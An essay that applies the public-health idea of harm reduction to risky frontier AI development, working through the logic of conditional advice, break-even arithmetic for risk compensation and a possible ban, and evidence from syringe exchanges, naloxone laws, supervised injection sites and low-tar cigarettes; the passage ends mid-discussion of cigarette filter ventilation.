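# Harm Reduction for Risky Frontier AI Development: Safety Advice to Developers Who Will Go Ahead Anyway

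## What conditional safety advice is and how to tell whether it works

Harm reduction is policy that makes a risky practice less damaging without requiring people to stop it. The idea developed in public health, and its best-known example is the needle exchange, which gives clean syringes to people who inject drugs whether or not they mean to quit. In *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), part of a report on tobacco, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined harm reduction as policy that assumes the unwanted behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total damage, including the damage from those who continue. A policy can fit this definition and still fail to lower harm. The Institute added that it is rarely possible to tell from theory alone whether a given policy lowers harm, and that a policy aimed only at abstinence may sometimes do best.

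Much harm reduction consists of advice. Conditional safety advice has the form "you should not do X, but if you do X, take precaution Y", while abstinence advice stops at "do not do X". For example, a teacher who urges teenagers to wait before having sex and then explains contraception is giving conditional advice, and may hold the same view of teenage sex as a teacher who gives only abstinence advice. The psychologist G. Alan Marlatt, in *Harm reduction*, treated abstinence as the ideal outcome while accepting lesser improvements. The advice about precautions matters most for people who will go ahead with a risky practice whatever advisers say. In AI, that person is the committed developer.

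Some AI developers release powerful models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on such releases, is concerned about fine-tuning by outsiders, since further training can add abilities to a model or remove its safeguards.

Other developers deploy autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on software, accounts or the web. An agent can mistakenly delete a file or send a payment before anyone has checked the action.

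Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever outcomes earn a reward. They can run this training on live products, networks or services. Whatever the model tries while learning then affects real users and machines, whereas a sealed test environment would contain it.

Writers on AI have rarely applied the term "harm reduction" to developers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of the rules that AI companies set for their users, uses the term in its ordinary sense, noting that company bans on content about illegal drugs may hinder social services that practise harm reduction. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai security is harm reduction*, comes much closer to applying it to developers. Its author, who works on AI security, starts from Prevention Point, a needle exchange that AIDS activists founded in Philadelphia in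 the early 1990s, when the law treated needles as drug paraphernalia. The city got an exemption after arrests and a legal battle. The author expects AI companies to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, with or without anyone's approval, and reasons that the work might as well be secure. The post is only a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements. No one seems to have published a developed treatment that defines harm reduction for AI developers and tests it against evidence.

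### Why the advice is coherent

Philosophers call the second half of "Do not do X, but if you do, do it this way" a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that such an obligation tells people what they ought to do if they break some other obligation. For example, you ought to keep your promise to a friend, but if you break it, you ought to apologise. Advice of this form can sound like a contradiction, or like permission with a disclaimer, but ordinary morality and law are full of such rules, including the fine for an overdue library book.

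They are harder to write down in formal logic than one would expect. Roderick Chisholm published the classic puzzle in 1963, and McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, a survey of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), set it out in four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
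4. Jones does not go.

All four sentences can plainly be true at once, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them. In symbols, O means "it ought to be that", g means "Jones goes" and t means "Jones tells them". The system derives Ot (Jones ought to tell them) from Og and O(g → t). It also derives O¬t (he ought not to tell them) from the third sentence and the fact that he does not go. An axiom of the system rules out conflicting obligations, so the four sentences are inconsistent within it.

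James Forrester's gentle murder paradox of 1984 comes closer to safety advice. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. Smith does kill her, so it seems to follow that he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, and in standard deontic logic whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory, so Smith ought to kill his mother. By the same reasoning, an adviser who tells a determined developer "if you release the model, run safety tests first" seems to be telling it that it ought to release the model, because releasing after tests entails releasing.

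Logicians have mostly blamed the formal system or the translation into it, because the original sentences are clearly consistent. Hector-Neri Castañeda's approach, as McNamara and Prakken describe it, suggests that the obligation covers only the gentleness, not the killing. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) argues that Forrester's puzzle is ill-formulated.

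For advice, the most useful repair is a ranking of possible situations, which Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* covers in detail. On this account "if p, it ought to be that q" is true when q holds in all the best situations where p holds. An unconditional "it ought to be that q" is true when q holds in all the best situations without restriction. Now rank three situations for an AI developer:

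- best: the developer does not release the model;
- worse: the developer releases it after safety tests;
- worst: the developer releases it untested.

In the best situation overall, the developer does not release, so it ought not to release. In the best situation where it does release, it also tests, so if it releases, it ought to test. Both pieces of advice are true under the same ranking, so they are consistent. The adviser ranks release without tests below release with tests but permits neither. In these logics, an act is permissible only if it is false that one ought to refrain from it, and the developer ought to refrain from both kinds of release.

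With this repair, an adviser can no longer automatically infer "they ought to test" from "if they release, they ought to test" and "they will release". This raises the question of what such conditionals are for, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the central challenge for the approach. Logicians usually answer by allowing the inference once the condition is settled in some sense. The sense matters for safety advice because, if "settled" means "too late to change", the duty to test before release arises only after the time for testing has passed. McNamara and Prakken find the same fault in Chisholm's example, where Jones can decide to stay at home while he still has time to go, so his decision alone does not make it too late to change.

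José Carmo and Andrew Jones dealt with this by distinguishing what is fixed given an agent's decisions from what would stay fixed even if the agent decided otherwise. A committed developer's release is fixed only by its decision. In their system, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the developer can then have an "actual" obligation to test, while the "ideal" obligation not to release still stands and is violated. An objection in the encyclopedia's article is that Carmo and Jones leave it unclear which obligation should guide action. This objection has less force for an outside adviser deciding what to recommend, who cannot alter the release but can still influence the testing. The developer, however, can avoid the release until it happens, so it cannot cite the advice to "test first" as a reason why releasing became acceptable.

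### Counting acts and harm per act

Consistency does not show that the advice works. People may take the advice as permission even though it doesn't logically imply any, and opponents of harm reduction have long complained that it sends the wrong message. The psychologist Robert MacCoun took up that complaint in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), where he distinguished three ways of dealing with a risky behaviour: discouraging people from engaging in it, getting them to do it less, and reducing the damage when they do it. The three can be combined, but progress on one may set back another. MacCoun accepted that opposition to harm reduction rests partly on this trade-off and partly on more symbolic reactions.

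The arithmetic behind the framework is simple:

total harm = number of acts × average harm per act

In 1995, Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins described total drug harm as the number of acts multiplied by the harm per act, in a passage that Marlatt quotes in *Harm Reduction* (1996). MacCoun and Reuter later split the number of acts into the number of people involved and how much each one does. For AI, the acts are releases, deployments or training runs, and harm per act must include harm to third parties who did not choose the risk.

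Suppose advice cuts average harm per act by a fraction r and raises the number of acts by a fraction g. Total harm becomes (1 + g)(1 − r) times what it was. It falls only if that product is below 1, which means

g < r / (1 − r)

The less harm advice removes per act, the smaller the increase in the number of acts that would cancel its benefit. If advice removes 40% of the harm per act, the number of acts can grow by up to 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6) before the benefit disappears. If it removes 10%, growth of 11% is enough to cancel the benefit.

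Precautions that work well in a test can easily have a small r, because r depends on how many people follow the advice. Lap and shoulder belts roughly halve the risk of moderate to fatal injury for front-seat occupants who wear them, according to figures that the Institute of Medicine cites. Yet belt laws had only a modest effect on road deaths, partly because many drivers did not comply, and unsafe drivers may have been the least likely to start wearing belts. If one committed developer in five adopts a safety measure that halves the harm of a model release, and all the committed developers' releases are equally dangerous, r is 10%. If the careless developers are the ones who ignore the measure, r is lower.

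The formula also assumes that the additional acts are as safe as the improved old ones, but newcomers might take up the practice without the precaution. The old acts would then cause (1 − r) of the original harm and the new ones would add a further g, so total harm would fall only if g < r. For a 40% improvement, the tolerable growth drops from 67% to 40%.

Both r and g are hard to observe. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, warned that harm need not be proportional to use, and judged the available measures of drug harm even worse than those of drug use. The difficulty is greater for AI when most of the expected harm comes from rare, very large accidents, because an observer can learn little about the average harm per release from a hundred uneventful ones.

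### Adding the chance of a ban

So far the calculation leaves out the law. Suppose lawmakers might ban the practice, that the probability of a ban is B, and that a ban would stop the practice entirely. Without the advice, expected harm is (1 − B) times the harm of the unrestricted practice. If the advice also lowers the probability of a ban by d, the figure becomes (1 − B + d)(1 − r), with the number of acts unchanged. The advice helps only when

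d < (1 − B) · r / (1 − r)

Suppose a ban has a 20% chance of passing and safety advice removes 10% of the harm from each release. The advice reduces expected harm only if it lowers the chance of a ban by less than about 9 percentage points (0.8 × 0.111). If it makes lawmakers comfortable enough that the chance falls from 20% to 11%, the whole gain is lost, even though each release is safer.

| Cut in harm per act (r) | Growth in acts that cancels the gain, with no ban in prospect | Fall in a 20% chance of a ban that cancels the gain, with acts unchanged |
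|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4 points |
| 10% | 11% | 9 points |
| 20% | 25% | 20 points, the entire chance |
| 40% | 67% | no fall is large enough |

The last two rows use a shortcut, which is to compare r with B. Advice can at most eliminate the chance of a ban, so if r is larger than B and the number of acts stays the same, the advice helps even if it does so. The danger is in recommending weak precautions when strong regulation is a real possibility.

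Side effects also add up. With r at 10% and B at 20%, the tolerable loss in the ban's probability falls from about 9 percentage points to under 5 if the number of acts grows by just 5%. But few laws stop a practice completely. If the law would only halve the number of acts, losing the entire 20% chance of passing it would exactly cancel a 10% cut in harm per act. Anyone who uses the ban formula therefore has to say which law they mean and what it would achieve.

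### Three routes to more harm

Advice could increase total harm by changing how the person advised behaves, by encouraging others to imitate them, or by weakening support for restrictions. Each of these effects requires different evidence, though critics often group them together as "sending the wrong message".

Risk compensation, which economists often call moral hazard, is the tendency to take more risk because a precaution makes each act seem safer. A developer who has added a safety filter might release more models, which raises g, or release a more dangerous one, which reduces r. Research reviewed by the Institute of Medicine found that drivers of safer cars did speed more, but deaths and injuries still fell. This refuted the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became so much less careful that they more than cancelled the benefit. One 1993 study estimated that air bags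 reduced deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, but it also found more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car. Total harm fell, but some of it shifted to people who had not chosen the risk. That pattern matters for AI because third parties would bear much of the damage.

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans found that users did not measurably change their behaviour when a safety measure was barely visible to them. Conditional advice cannot have that advantage, because the developer has to know about the precaution to take it.

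A commenter on *ai security is harm reduction* raised a more strategic version of the worry. AI companies may announce that they will go ahead no matter what, and put their resources into speed, because they expect others to make the work safe. If so, some developers who look committed would hesitate if they didn't expect help. Whether a given developer reasons this way is an empirical question, separate from whether the helper shares the blame. The comment gives no evidence that any company does.

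Safety advice can lead people the adviser never addressed to imitate the risky practice. The Institute of Medicine describes how a practice that seems less dangerous can draw in beginners, keep current users from quitting and tempt former users back. Similarly, a smaller AI developer might read a published checklist for open-weight release and conclude that careful companies now regard such releases as normal. Using a model of addiction in which a safer substitute helps existing users but may attract abstainers, the economists John Cawley and Davide Dragone showed that advocates and opponents of harm reduction are each right under different conditions. Another modelling study, *When in a drug epidemic should the policy objective switch*, suggests that harm reduction may always have suited injection drug use in Australia, while for cocaine in the United States it may have been a mistake earlier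 and could be sound later.

School programmes on sex and contraception are a close test of conditional advice, since some of them tell teenagers how to act responsibly if they choose to have sex. A 1997 review by Douglas Kirby and Karin Coyle covered 11 studies that had measured how often teenagers had intercourse, and none found a significant increase. This is evidence against both imitation and risk compensation. But some programmes also achieved little. In Seattle, students took large numbers of free condoms from their schools, yet neither sexual activity nor condom use rose, possibly because the free condoms replaced ones they would have got elsewhere. In the formulas, both g and r were near zero. Such advice does no damage by itself, but it has no benefit to offset even a small loss of support for regulation.

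The ban formula captures one route, weaker support for restrictions. This route depends on legitimation, which means making a practice more acceptable to those who do it, to imitators or to lawmakers. Researchers writing in Scientific American surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that some people morally oppose an activity because of the harm it causes. Making the activity safer can make it more morally acceptable to them. This may be reasonable, since someone who opposed a practice only because it was dangerous should oppose it less when it becomes less dangerous. The problem arises when approval rises faster than safety, which sellers of a risky product have a strong incentive to encourage. For example, a developer that adopts a precaution that cuts risk by 10% and describes its release as "responsible" may reduce opposition by far more than 10%.

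This last effect is also the hardest to detect. Risk compensation should show up in what the advised developer does next, and imitation in the number of developers who take up the practice. But when a law fails to pass, it is hard to tell whether the advice contributed, because legislatures reject bills for many reasons and nobody observes the debate that would have taken place without the advice. MacCoun (1996), in *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, found needle exchanges encouraging but accepted that some harm-reduction measures might increase total harm. The Institute of Medicine went further for tobacco, arguing that wrongly accepting a product as harm-reducing should be treated as a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one.

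## Clean syringes, supervised injection and overdose reversal

Needle exchanges began in response to the spread of HIV among people who injected drugs in the 1980s. They opened across Europe and eventually in the United States (Brookings, 2024). According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Syringe Distribution Programs Can Improve Public Health During the Opioid Overdose Crisis* (2021), people who use drugs helped develop them. An exchange goes further than advice because it supplies the equipment. Its message is still conditional: it is better not to inject, but if you do, use a clean needle. Supervised injection and the overdose-reversal drug naloxone apply the same approach to overdoses. Critics have long charged that all three encourage drug use, and some economists have found evidence that supports the charge.

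### What each service does

HIV and hepatitis C can spread through blood left in used syringes. A syringe exchange gives out sterile syringes and collects used ones, so fewer people inject with a syringe that someone else has used. A sterile syringe doesn't make an overdose less likely, and a person who injects heroin mixed with fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, can still die of one. Many exchanges also supply naloxone and refer clients to treatment.

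At a supervised site, clients take drugs they bought elsewhere while trained staff watch. Opioids kill by suppressing breathing, often when the person is alone, and staff can give oxygen or naloxone. The first officially acknowledged site opened in the Netherlands in the 1970s, before the HIV epidemic (Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril, 2023, *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City*). North America's first legal site, Insite, opened in Vancouver in 2003. *Estimated Drug Overdose Deaths Averted by North America's First Medically-Supervised Safer Injection* reports that fatal overdoses in the city had reached unprecedented levels at the end of the 1990s, and that the neighbourhood around the site had an open drug market and explosive outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis.

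Naloxone temporarily blocks the effects of opioids and restores breathing. American regulators approved it in 1971, but legal risks long discouraged people outside medicine from carrying it. Since 2010 a growing number of states have passed naloxone access laws, which let lay people give it to someone who has overdosed. A second person normally has to give the drug, because someone who has stopped breathing cannot take it unaided.

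A clean syringe reduces the infection risk of each injection but not the overdose risk. If a syringe exchange causes any extra injecting, it can lower HIV infections while raising overdose deaths, so an estimate of its effect on total harm has to include both.

### HIV, overdose deaths and crime

Most of the evidence on HIV comes from studies that follow people who inject drugs and compare rates of new infection between those who use needle exchanges and those who don't. *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission among people who inject drugs* (Aspinall et al., 2014) pooled 12 such studies and found that exchange users became infected at 0.66 times the rate of non-users. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 0.43 to 1.01, which just includes no effect (a ratio of 1). In the six better-designed studies,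 the ratio was 0.42, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.81.

These people were not randomly assigned to exchanges. Those who attend may be more careful than other injectors or may be the heaviest users, so the comparison could err in either direction. *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the existing systematic reviews and found support for an effect on HIV, but mixed results for hepatitis C. Roll Call's *Syringe services in limbo under Trump, risking hepatitis C progress* (2026) gives a 50% reduction for both diseases, which is a reasonable approximation for HIV but looks more certain than the evidence supports for hepatitis C.

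The best-known result on supervised injection comes from Vancouver. Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction in overdose mortality*, compared overdose deaths within 500 metres of Insite with deaths in the rest of the city, before and after it opened. The study used nearly 300 coroner's reports from 2001 to 2005, according to *Landmark study*, a summary by BCCSU, a Vancouver research centre. The death rate near Insite fell by 35%, from 253.8 per 100,000 person-years to about 165. Elsewhere it fell by 9.3%, from 7.6 to 6.9. If the rate near Insite had fallen by only 9.3%, it would have been about 230, so the actual rate was some 28% below that.

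The statistical evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. The difference between the two areas had a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the starting rate near Insite had a confidence interval from 187 to 320. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of reviews, rated the certainty of the evidence on supervised sites as low or very low. It also covers Sydney, where deaths near the supervised site fell from about four a month to one, but that site opened in 2001, when a heroin shortage was reducing overdose deaths across Australia.

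Insite's size also makes it harder to credit the site with the whole 28% fall in deaths. The site had 12 injection seats and supervised just over 500 injections on an average day, in a neighbourhood with about 5,000 people who injected drugs, according to Columbia University's *Drug Overdose Deaths Decline 35% After Opening of Supervised Injection Site*. If each of them injected once a day on average, Insite covered a tenth of local injections, and less if they injected more often. Supervising a tenth of injections could cut deaths by 28% only if those injections were unusually dangerous, or if clients learned habits that protected them elsewhere. Both are possible, and a site like this attracts people at high risk. Something else in the neighbourhood may also have changed. The firmer finding is that nobody had died of an overdose inside Insite.

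New York opened the first two officially sanctioned supervised injection sites in the United States in November 2021. By February 2023, about 2,300 clients had visited some 55,000 times, and staff had intervened in more than 700 overdoses without a death. Many of those people would have survived anyway, so the number of lives saved is smaller than the number of overdoses.

Chalfin and colleagues studied crime, the neighbours' main worry. They compared changes around the two sites with changes around 17 New York syringe programmes that offered no supervised drug use. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all the areas alike, such as the citywide rise in crime at the time. They counted police reports, arrests and calls to city phone lines in an area of about six blocks around each location, from January 2019 to December 2022.

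| Outcome near the two sites | Change relative to comparison areas | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime reports | −7.8% | −25.8% to +14.5% |
| Property crime reports | +2.1% | −17.0% to +25.6% |
| Nuisance calls | +2.5% | −30.1% to +50.3% |
| Drug arrests | −82.7% | −89.9% to −70.4% |
| Criminal court summonses | −87.9% | −91.9% to −81.9% |

Chalfin and colleagues found no significant increase in crime or nuisance. Their confidence intervals include rises of up to 14% in violent crime and 25% in property crime, but exclude larger ones. All the comparison areas already had a syringe programme, so the study measures the effect of adding supervised drug use to an existing service, not of opening a neighbourhood's first drug service.

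The steep drop in drug arrests and court summonses probably reflects police policy more than drug use. The mayor supported the sites, and the city wanted clients to come without fear of arrest, so Chalfin and colleagues suggest treating the sites and the lighter policing as one combined intervention. The case is relevant to worries about legitimation because it is a clear example of a safety service changing how officials enforce the law, although the city intended the change.

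### The evidence for risk compensation

*Are Syringe Exchange Programs Helpful or Harmful?* (Packham, 2019) reports the most troubling finding about syringe programmes, that new exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2% but raised rates of opioid-related deaths and hospitalisations. The Journal of Public Economics published a later version in 2022. According to *Academic sparring*, a press article on the published version, Packham compared American counties that opened exchanges between 2008 and 2016 with counties that did not. HIV and overdose rates had each followed similar trends in the two groups until the exchanges opened, and then diverged. The article puts the fall in HIV at 15%.

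Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found something similar for naloxone in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018). States passed their naloxone access laws at different times, which allowed them to treat the laws as a natural experiment. They reported that wider access led to more opioid-related emergency visits and theft, with no reduction in opioid deaths. In the Midwest, they found a 14% increase in deaths. They called the results consistent with the hypothesis that naloxone access encourages riskier behaviour.

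The idea behind that hypothesis is plausible, and some supporters of harm reduction accept it. A reviewer of the paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank, compared naloxone with all-wheel drive, which can lead people to take more risks on snowy roads. Someone who knows a friend has naloxone might take a larger dose or try a drug they would otherwise avoid.

The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), is more restrained. It still reports more emergency visits and thefts, but describes "no net measurable reduction" in deaths. It concludes that naloxone has a clear and important role, though it may do little to reduce total deaths without complementary efforts. Anyone who cites the 2018 paper to claim that naloxone kills people is relying on a draft's stronger wording and on a result for one region.

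Rees and colleagues reached a more favourable answer to the same question in *With a Little Help from My Friends*. They used national death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that adopting a naloxone access law was associated with 9 to 11% fewer opioid-related deaths.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement over naloxone comes from when and where the researchers looked. Rees and colleagues' data end in 2014, before fentanyl had spread through most of the American drug supply. Doleac and Mukherjee concentrated on cities, and their results varied by region. Fentanyl reached different regions at different times. If it arrived in a state soon after a naloxone law passed, researchers using a statistical model can easily mistake the fentanyl deaths for an effect of the law.

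Whether a state has a naloxone law is also a poor measure of how much naloxone people have. The law lets people carry and administer the drug, but pharmacies have to stock it and somebody has to pay for it, so two states that pass the same law in the same year can end up with very different supplies. The laws often came with others, such as Good Samaritan laws, which protect people from prosecution for drug possession if they call for help during an overdose. More calls for help mean more emergency visits, even if nobody uses more drugs.

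Naloxone can increase emergency visits and theft by keeping people alive, even if nobody takes a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Someone it revives may go to hospital, return to using opioids and overdose again, resulting in two emergency visits where without naloxone there might have been a death and no visits. Survivors who steal to buy drugs also add to theft figures. A rise in emergency visits or theft is therefore not good evidence of risk compensation on its own. The absence of a fall in deaths is stronger evidence, although a study that detects no fall may have missed a modest one.

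By the break-even formula, a small difference in the number of overdoses would be enough to explain the gap between the two results. A 10% fall in deaths, the middle of Rees and colleagues' range, would disappear if the number of overdoses grew by a further 11% and each remained as survivable as before. The result would then match Doleac and Mukherjee's finding of no net fall. Nobody counts overdoses accurately enough to say whether that growth happened.

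Packham's result faces a similar timing problem, because counties tend to open exchanges when local drug problems are getting worse or when officials expect an outbreak. Packham partly addresses this by showing that the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the exchanges opened. But fentanyl could enter a local market within months, and similar earlier trends cannot rule out a shock that arrived at about the same time as the exchange. McKenna's main complaint, as the title *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments* indicates, is that the study neglects local conditions.

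The journalist Zachary Siegel raised a weaker objection in *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?* (2022), arguing that Packham's conclusions contradict 30 years of data. Most of those data predate the fentanyl era, and much of the research examined whether exchanges reduced infection or increased drug use. Exchanges could have done no harm in 1995 and some harm in 2015, when each additional injection was much more likely to kill.

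If an exchange cuts HIV infections per injection by 18.2%, the fall that Packham measured, then under the formula injecting can grow by 22% (0.182 ÷ 0.818) before infections return to their old level. If the exchange did increase injecting, the true margin was larger, because Packham measured the benefit that remained after the increase. There is no such margin for overdoses. A clean syringe doesn't reduce the risk of overdose, so any growth in injecting adds to deaths unless the exchange's other services, such as naloxone, make up for it.

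Whether total harm falls depends on how much of the harm from injecting comes from HIV. Let s be HIV's share, and suppose overdoses make up the rest. An 18.2% cut in HIV is cancelled out when overdose harm rises by

0.182 × s / (1 − s)

If HIV causes half the harm, overdose harm can rise by 18% before the benefit disappears, but if HIV causes a tenth of it, a 2% rise cancels the benefit. In the 1980s HIV was almost always fatal and heroin was comparatively weak, so HIV's share of the harm was large in places with an epidemic. Effective HIV treatment and fentanyl have since reduced that share in much of the United States, though a local outbreak can raise it again.

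The evidence that exchanges protect against HIV is strong, and even Packham, their most prominent critic among economists, found this effect. Naloxone reverses overdoses, but the effect of access laws on deaths is somewhere between nothing measurable and a reduction of about a tenth. The claim that these services increase deaths rests on Packham's study and Doleac and Mukherjee's early result for the Midwest. The spread of fentanyl is a serious rival explanation for both results, but neither is weak enough to dismiss. Modest risk compensation would fit nearly all the studies, including the favourable ones, because a service can reduce deaths overall even if it also leads people to take more risks.

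### "Sending the wrong message"

Opponents usually object to the message that a service sends. As governor of Maine, Paul LePage vetoed naloxone and Good Samaritan bills on the grounds that they would encourage drug use and hamper the police, according to a Cato Institute research brief. Sisk (2026), in *‘A Hard Time’ as Federal Cuts Hobble Efforts To Stop Overdoses*, reports that opponents of drug test strips, which detect fentanyl and other contaminants, similarly argue today that the strips abet drug use and draw attention away from abstinence-based recovery.

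The objection combines two claims. One is the empirical claim that people who see the government handing out syringes will conclude that injecting is acceptable or safe, so more of them will do it. For years after exchanges spread, researchers failed to find the increase in drug use that critics had predicted. Insite's evaluators found less public injecting, less syringe sharing and more people entering treatment. Packham's result is the main evidence on the other side, but Packham measured deaths and hospitalisations, which don't directly count people injecting and can rise because the drugs have become more dangerous.

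The other claim is that the state is morally wrong to help people do something it forbids, even if helping would save lives. A government that prosecutes people for possessing heroin and then gives them the equipment to inject it looks inconsistent, and it involves taxpayers who object. Studies of HIV rates can't refute this objection, because it would stand even if exchanges had no effect on drug use.

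The usual reply is that helping someone avoid HIV is not the same as helping them inject. The state can rank abstinence above injecting with a clean needle, and a clean needle above a dirty one, without contradiction. Supporters can add that refusing help also harms people who never chose the risk, such as the sexual partners of people who catch HIV from a syringe. These replies have force, but they don't fully answer the objection to complicity. Someone may accept the ranking and still think the state should not supply certain things. For example, many people who want prisoners to be safe would object to a prison giving inmates safer knives.

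But few critics apply the moral principle without exceptions. Almost everyone accepts that ambulance crews should treat people who have overdosed, and LePage's complaint about naloxone has lost most of its support in Washington, where the Trump administration pays for the drug. The dispute is now over where a government should draw the line between rescuing drug users and assisting them.

Another part of the objection is that such services will weaken lawmakers' resolve. In the United States, the reaction has often been the opposite. Pennsylvania's Senate voted in 2023 to ban supervised injection sites, and federal policy has since turned sharply against harm reduction. But heroin was illegal throughout, so the American record offers little guidance about a practice that no law yet forbids, such as releasing a powerful AI model. In that case, safety measures might reduce the pressure to pass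 a law at all.

### The American turn against harm reduction

Congress first banned federal spending on syringes in the 1980s. In 2016 it allowed federal money to pay for staff and other running costs at syringe exchanges, but still not for the syringes (Roll Call). In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (White House, 2025), which told the Department of Health and Human Services to stop certain grants from paying for harm reduction programmes and supervised drug use that "only facilitate illegal drug use". The order also directed the attorney general to review whether housing and homelessness programmes that run drug consumption sites or distribute drug equipment were breaking federal law, and to bring cases where appropriate.

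Trump's stated reasons concern public order. The order cites 274,224 people living on the streets on a single night, and high rates of addiction and mental illness among homeless people. It asserts, without offering evidence, that harm reduction programmes fail to achieve adequate outcomes. Chalfin and colleagues found evidence against the disorder argument. Calls to the city about homelessness fell by about 70% near New York's two sites relative to the comparison areas, although the interval around that estimate is wide.

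The first practical change was smaller than the language suggested. Five days after the order, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that awards many of the grants, sent a *Dear Colleague Letter* (2025) promising to stop funding "poorly defined so-called 'harm reduction' activities". Officials also complained in the letter that advocates had grouped naloxone with an ideological concept. Yet SAMHSA continued to fund naloxone, fentanyl and xylazine test strips, wound care and kits for disposing of used needles. It refused to fund items including syringes, pipes and sterile water for injecting. *The July 2025 Executive Order and the State of Harm Reduction* (2025), an August analysis by lawyers at the Network for Public Health Law, noted that drug-checking supplies would still be funded but warned that the administration was dividing overdose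 services into acceptable and unacceptable kinds.

SAMHSA changed what its grantees can fund in April 2026. Its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2026) bars them from using federal health funds to buy or distribute test strips meant for people who use drugs, or to fund hotlines whose main function is to keep callers company while they take drugs. Naloxone, condoms and needle disposal kits remain eligible. Police and health professionals can still use drug tests in their regular work.

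Test strips are a hard case for any rule that permits rescue and forbids assistance. A person uses the strip before taking the drug, so it can look like preparation. But a positive result may persuade them to take less, or to throw the drug away. The White House seemed undecided about the strips. In May 2026 its National Drug Control Strategy called them "an important tool", which conflicted with the new guidance, as Senator Markey's office pointed out when several Democratic senators protested against that guidance.

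The change soon affected small organisations. Sisk describes a volunteer group in Greenville, North Carolina, that had received just over $15,000 a year in federal money for test strips. Its 81-year-old director, Diannee Carden Glenn, now pays for them partly out of her Social Security. Exchanges have also lost support for running costs, because the administration no longer lets them use federal money to pay the people who hand out syringes. In a notice obtained by Roll Call, Minnesota's health department told grantees that it lacked the funds to keep supporting syringe programmes while it waited for federal decisions.

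It is too early to know how the cuts have affected infections or deaths. They could eventually provide a new test of Packham's result. If exchanges increase overdose deaths, those deaths should fall in counties that lose their exchanges, relative to other counties, while HIV rises. Researchers would have to separate that effect from changes in the drug supply, a problem that also makes the original study hard to interpret.

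Supervised sites face a more direct threat. A US federal law aimed at "crack houses" forbids keeping premises for drug use. The United States has three publicly recognised sites, two in New York and one in Providence, Rhode Island, compared with more than 200 in Europe, Canada and Australia, according to *Overdose Prevention Centers and Neighborhood Commercial Activity in New York City*. CBS News' *These NYC centers allow heroin and crack use in-house* reported that the New York sites were still open in August 2026, with the city's approval but not the federal government's. That month Representative Nicole Malliotakis urged the attorney general, Todd Blanche, to close them, according to McGreevy (2026), *House Republican urges new Trump AG Blanche to shut down Biden-era NYC*.

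Burlington, Vermont, wants to open another overdose prevention center. On November 16, 2026, the Justice Department sent the city a letter warning that its pilot site would violate federal law and raising the possibility of penalties (WAMC, *DOJ warns Burlington overdose prevention center violates federal law*, 2026). As of December 4, the city still planned to go ahead (Goldstein, *Despite Federal Warning, Burlington Plans to Proceed With Overdose-Prevention Center*, 2026).

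## Filtered cigarettes, low-tar cigarettes and vaping

In the 1950s, soon after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies began selling cigarettes that looked safer. They added filters, then lowered the tar and nicotine levels measured in a standard machine test. Public health authorities supported the change because many smokers could not or would not quit. Painting tar on the backs of mice had also given them cancer, so less tar seemed likely to mean less cancer. The advice to smokers became, in effect, "quit, but if you can't, smoke a low-tar brand".

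The advice failed. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, reviewed fifty years of changes in cigarette design and found no evidence that they had benefited public health. Unlike the people who run needle exchanges, the companies that sold low-tar cigarettes profited when their customers kept up the habit. Some of these companies now sell nicotine vapes, which have a better record.

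### How a cigarette can pass a tar test

The American test, known as the FTC method after the Federal Trade Commission, used a smoking machine that took a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Industry researchers had picked those puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s. The sales-weighted average tar yield of American cigarettes on this test fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997.

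A company could lower the score by reducing the number of puffs the machine took. Faster-burning paper did this. So did a longer paper wrap around the filter, because it made the machine stop earlier, though a person could still smoke the tobacco under the wrap. But the main innovation was filter ventilation, one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter. When the machine drew on the cigarette, air came in through the holes and diluted the smoke. Researchers tested 32 American brands, and the most heavily ventilated produced puffs that were 83% air.

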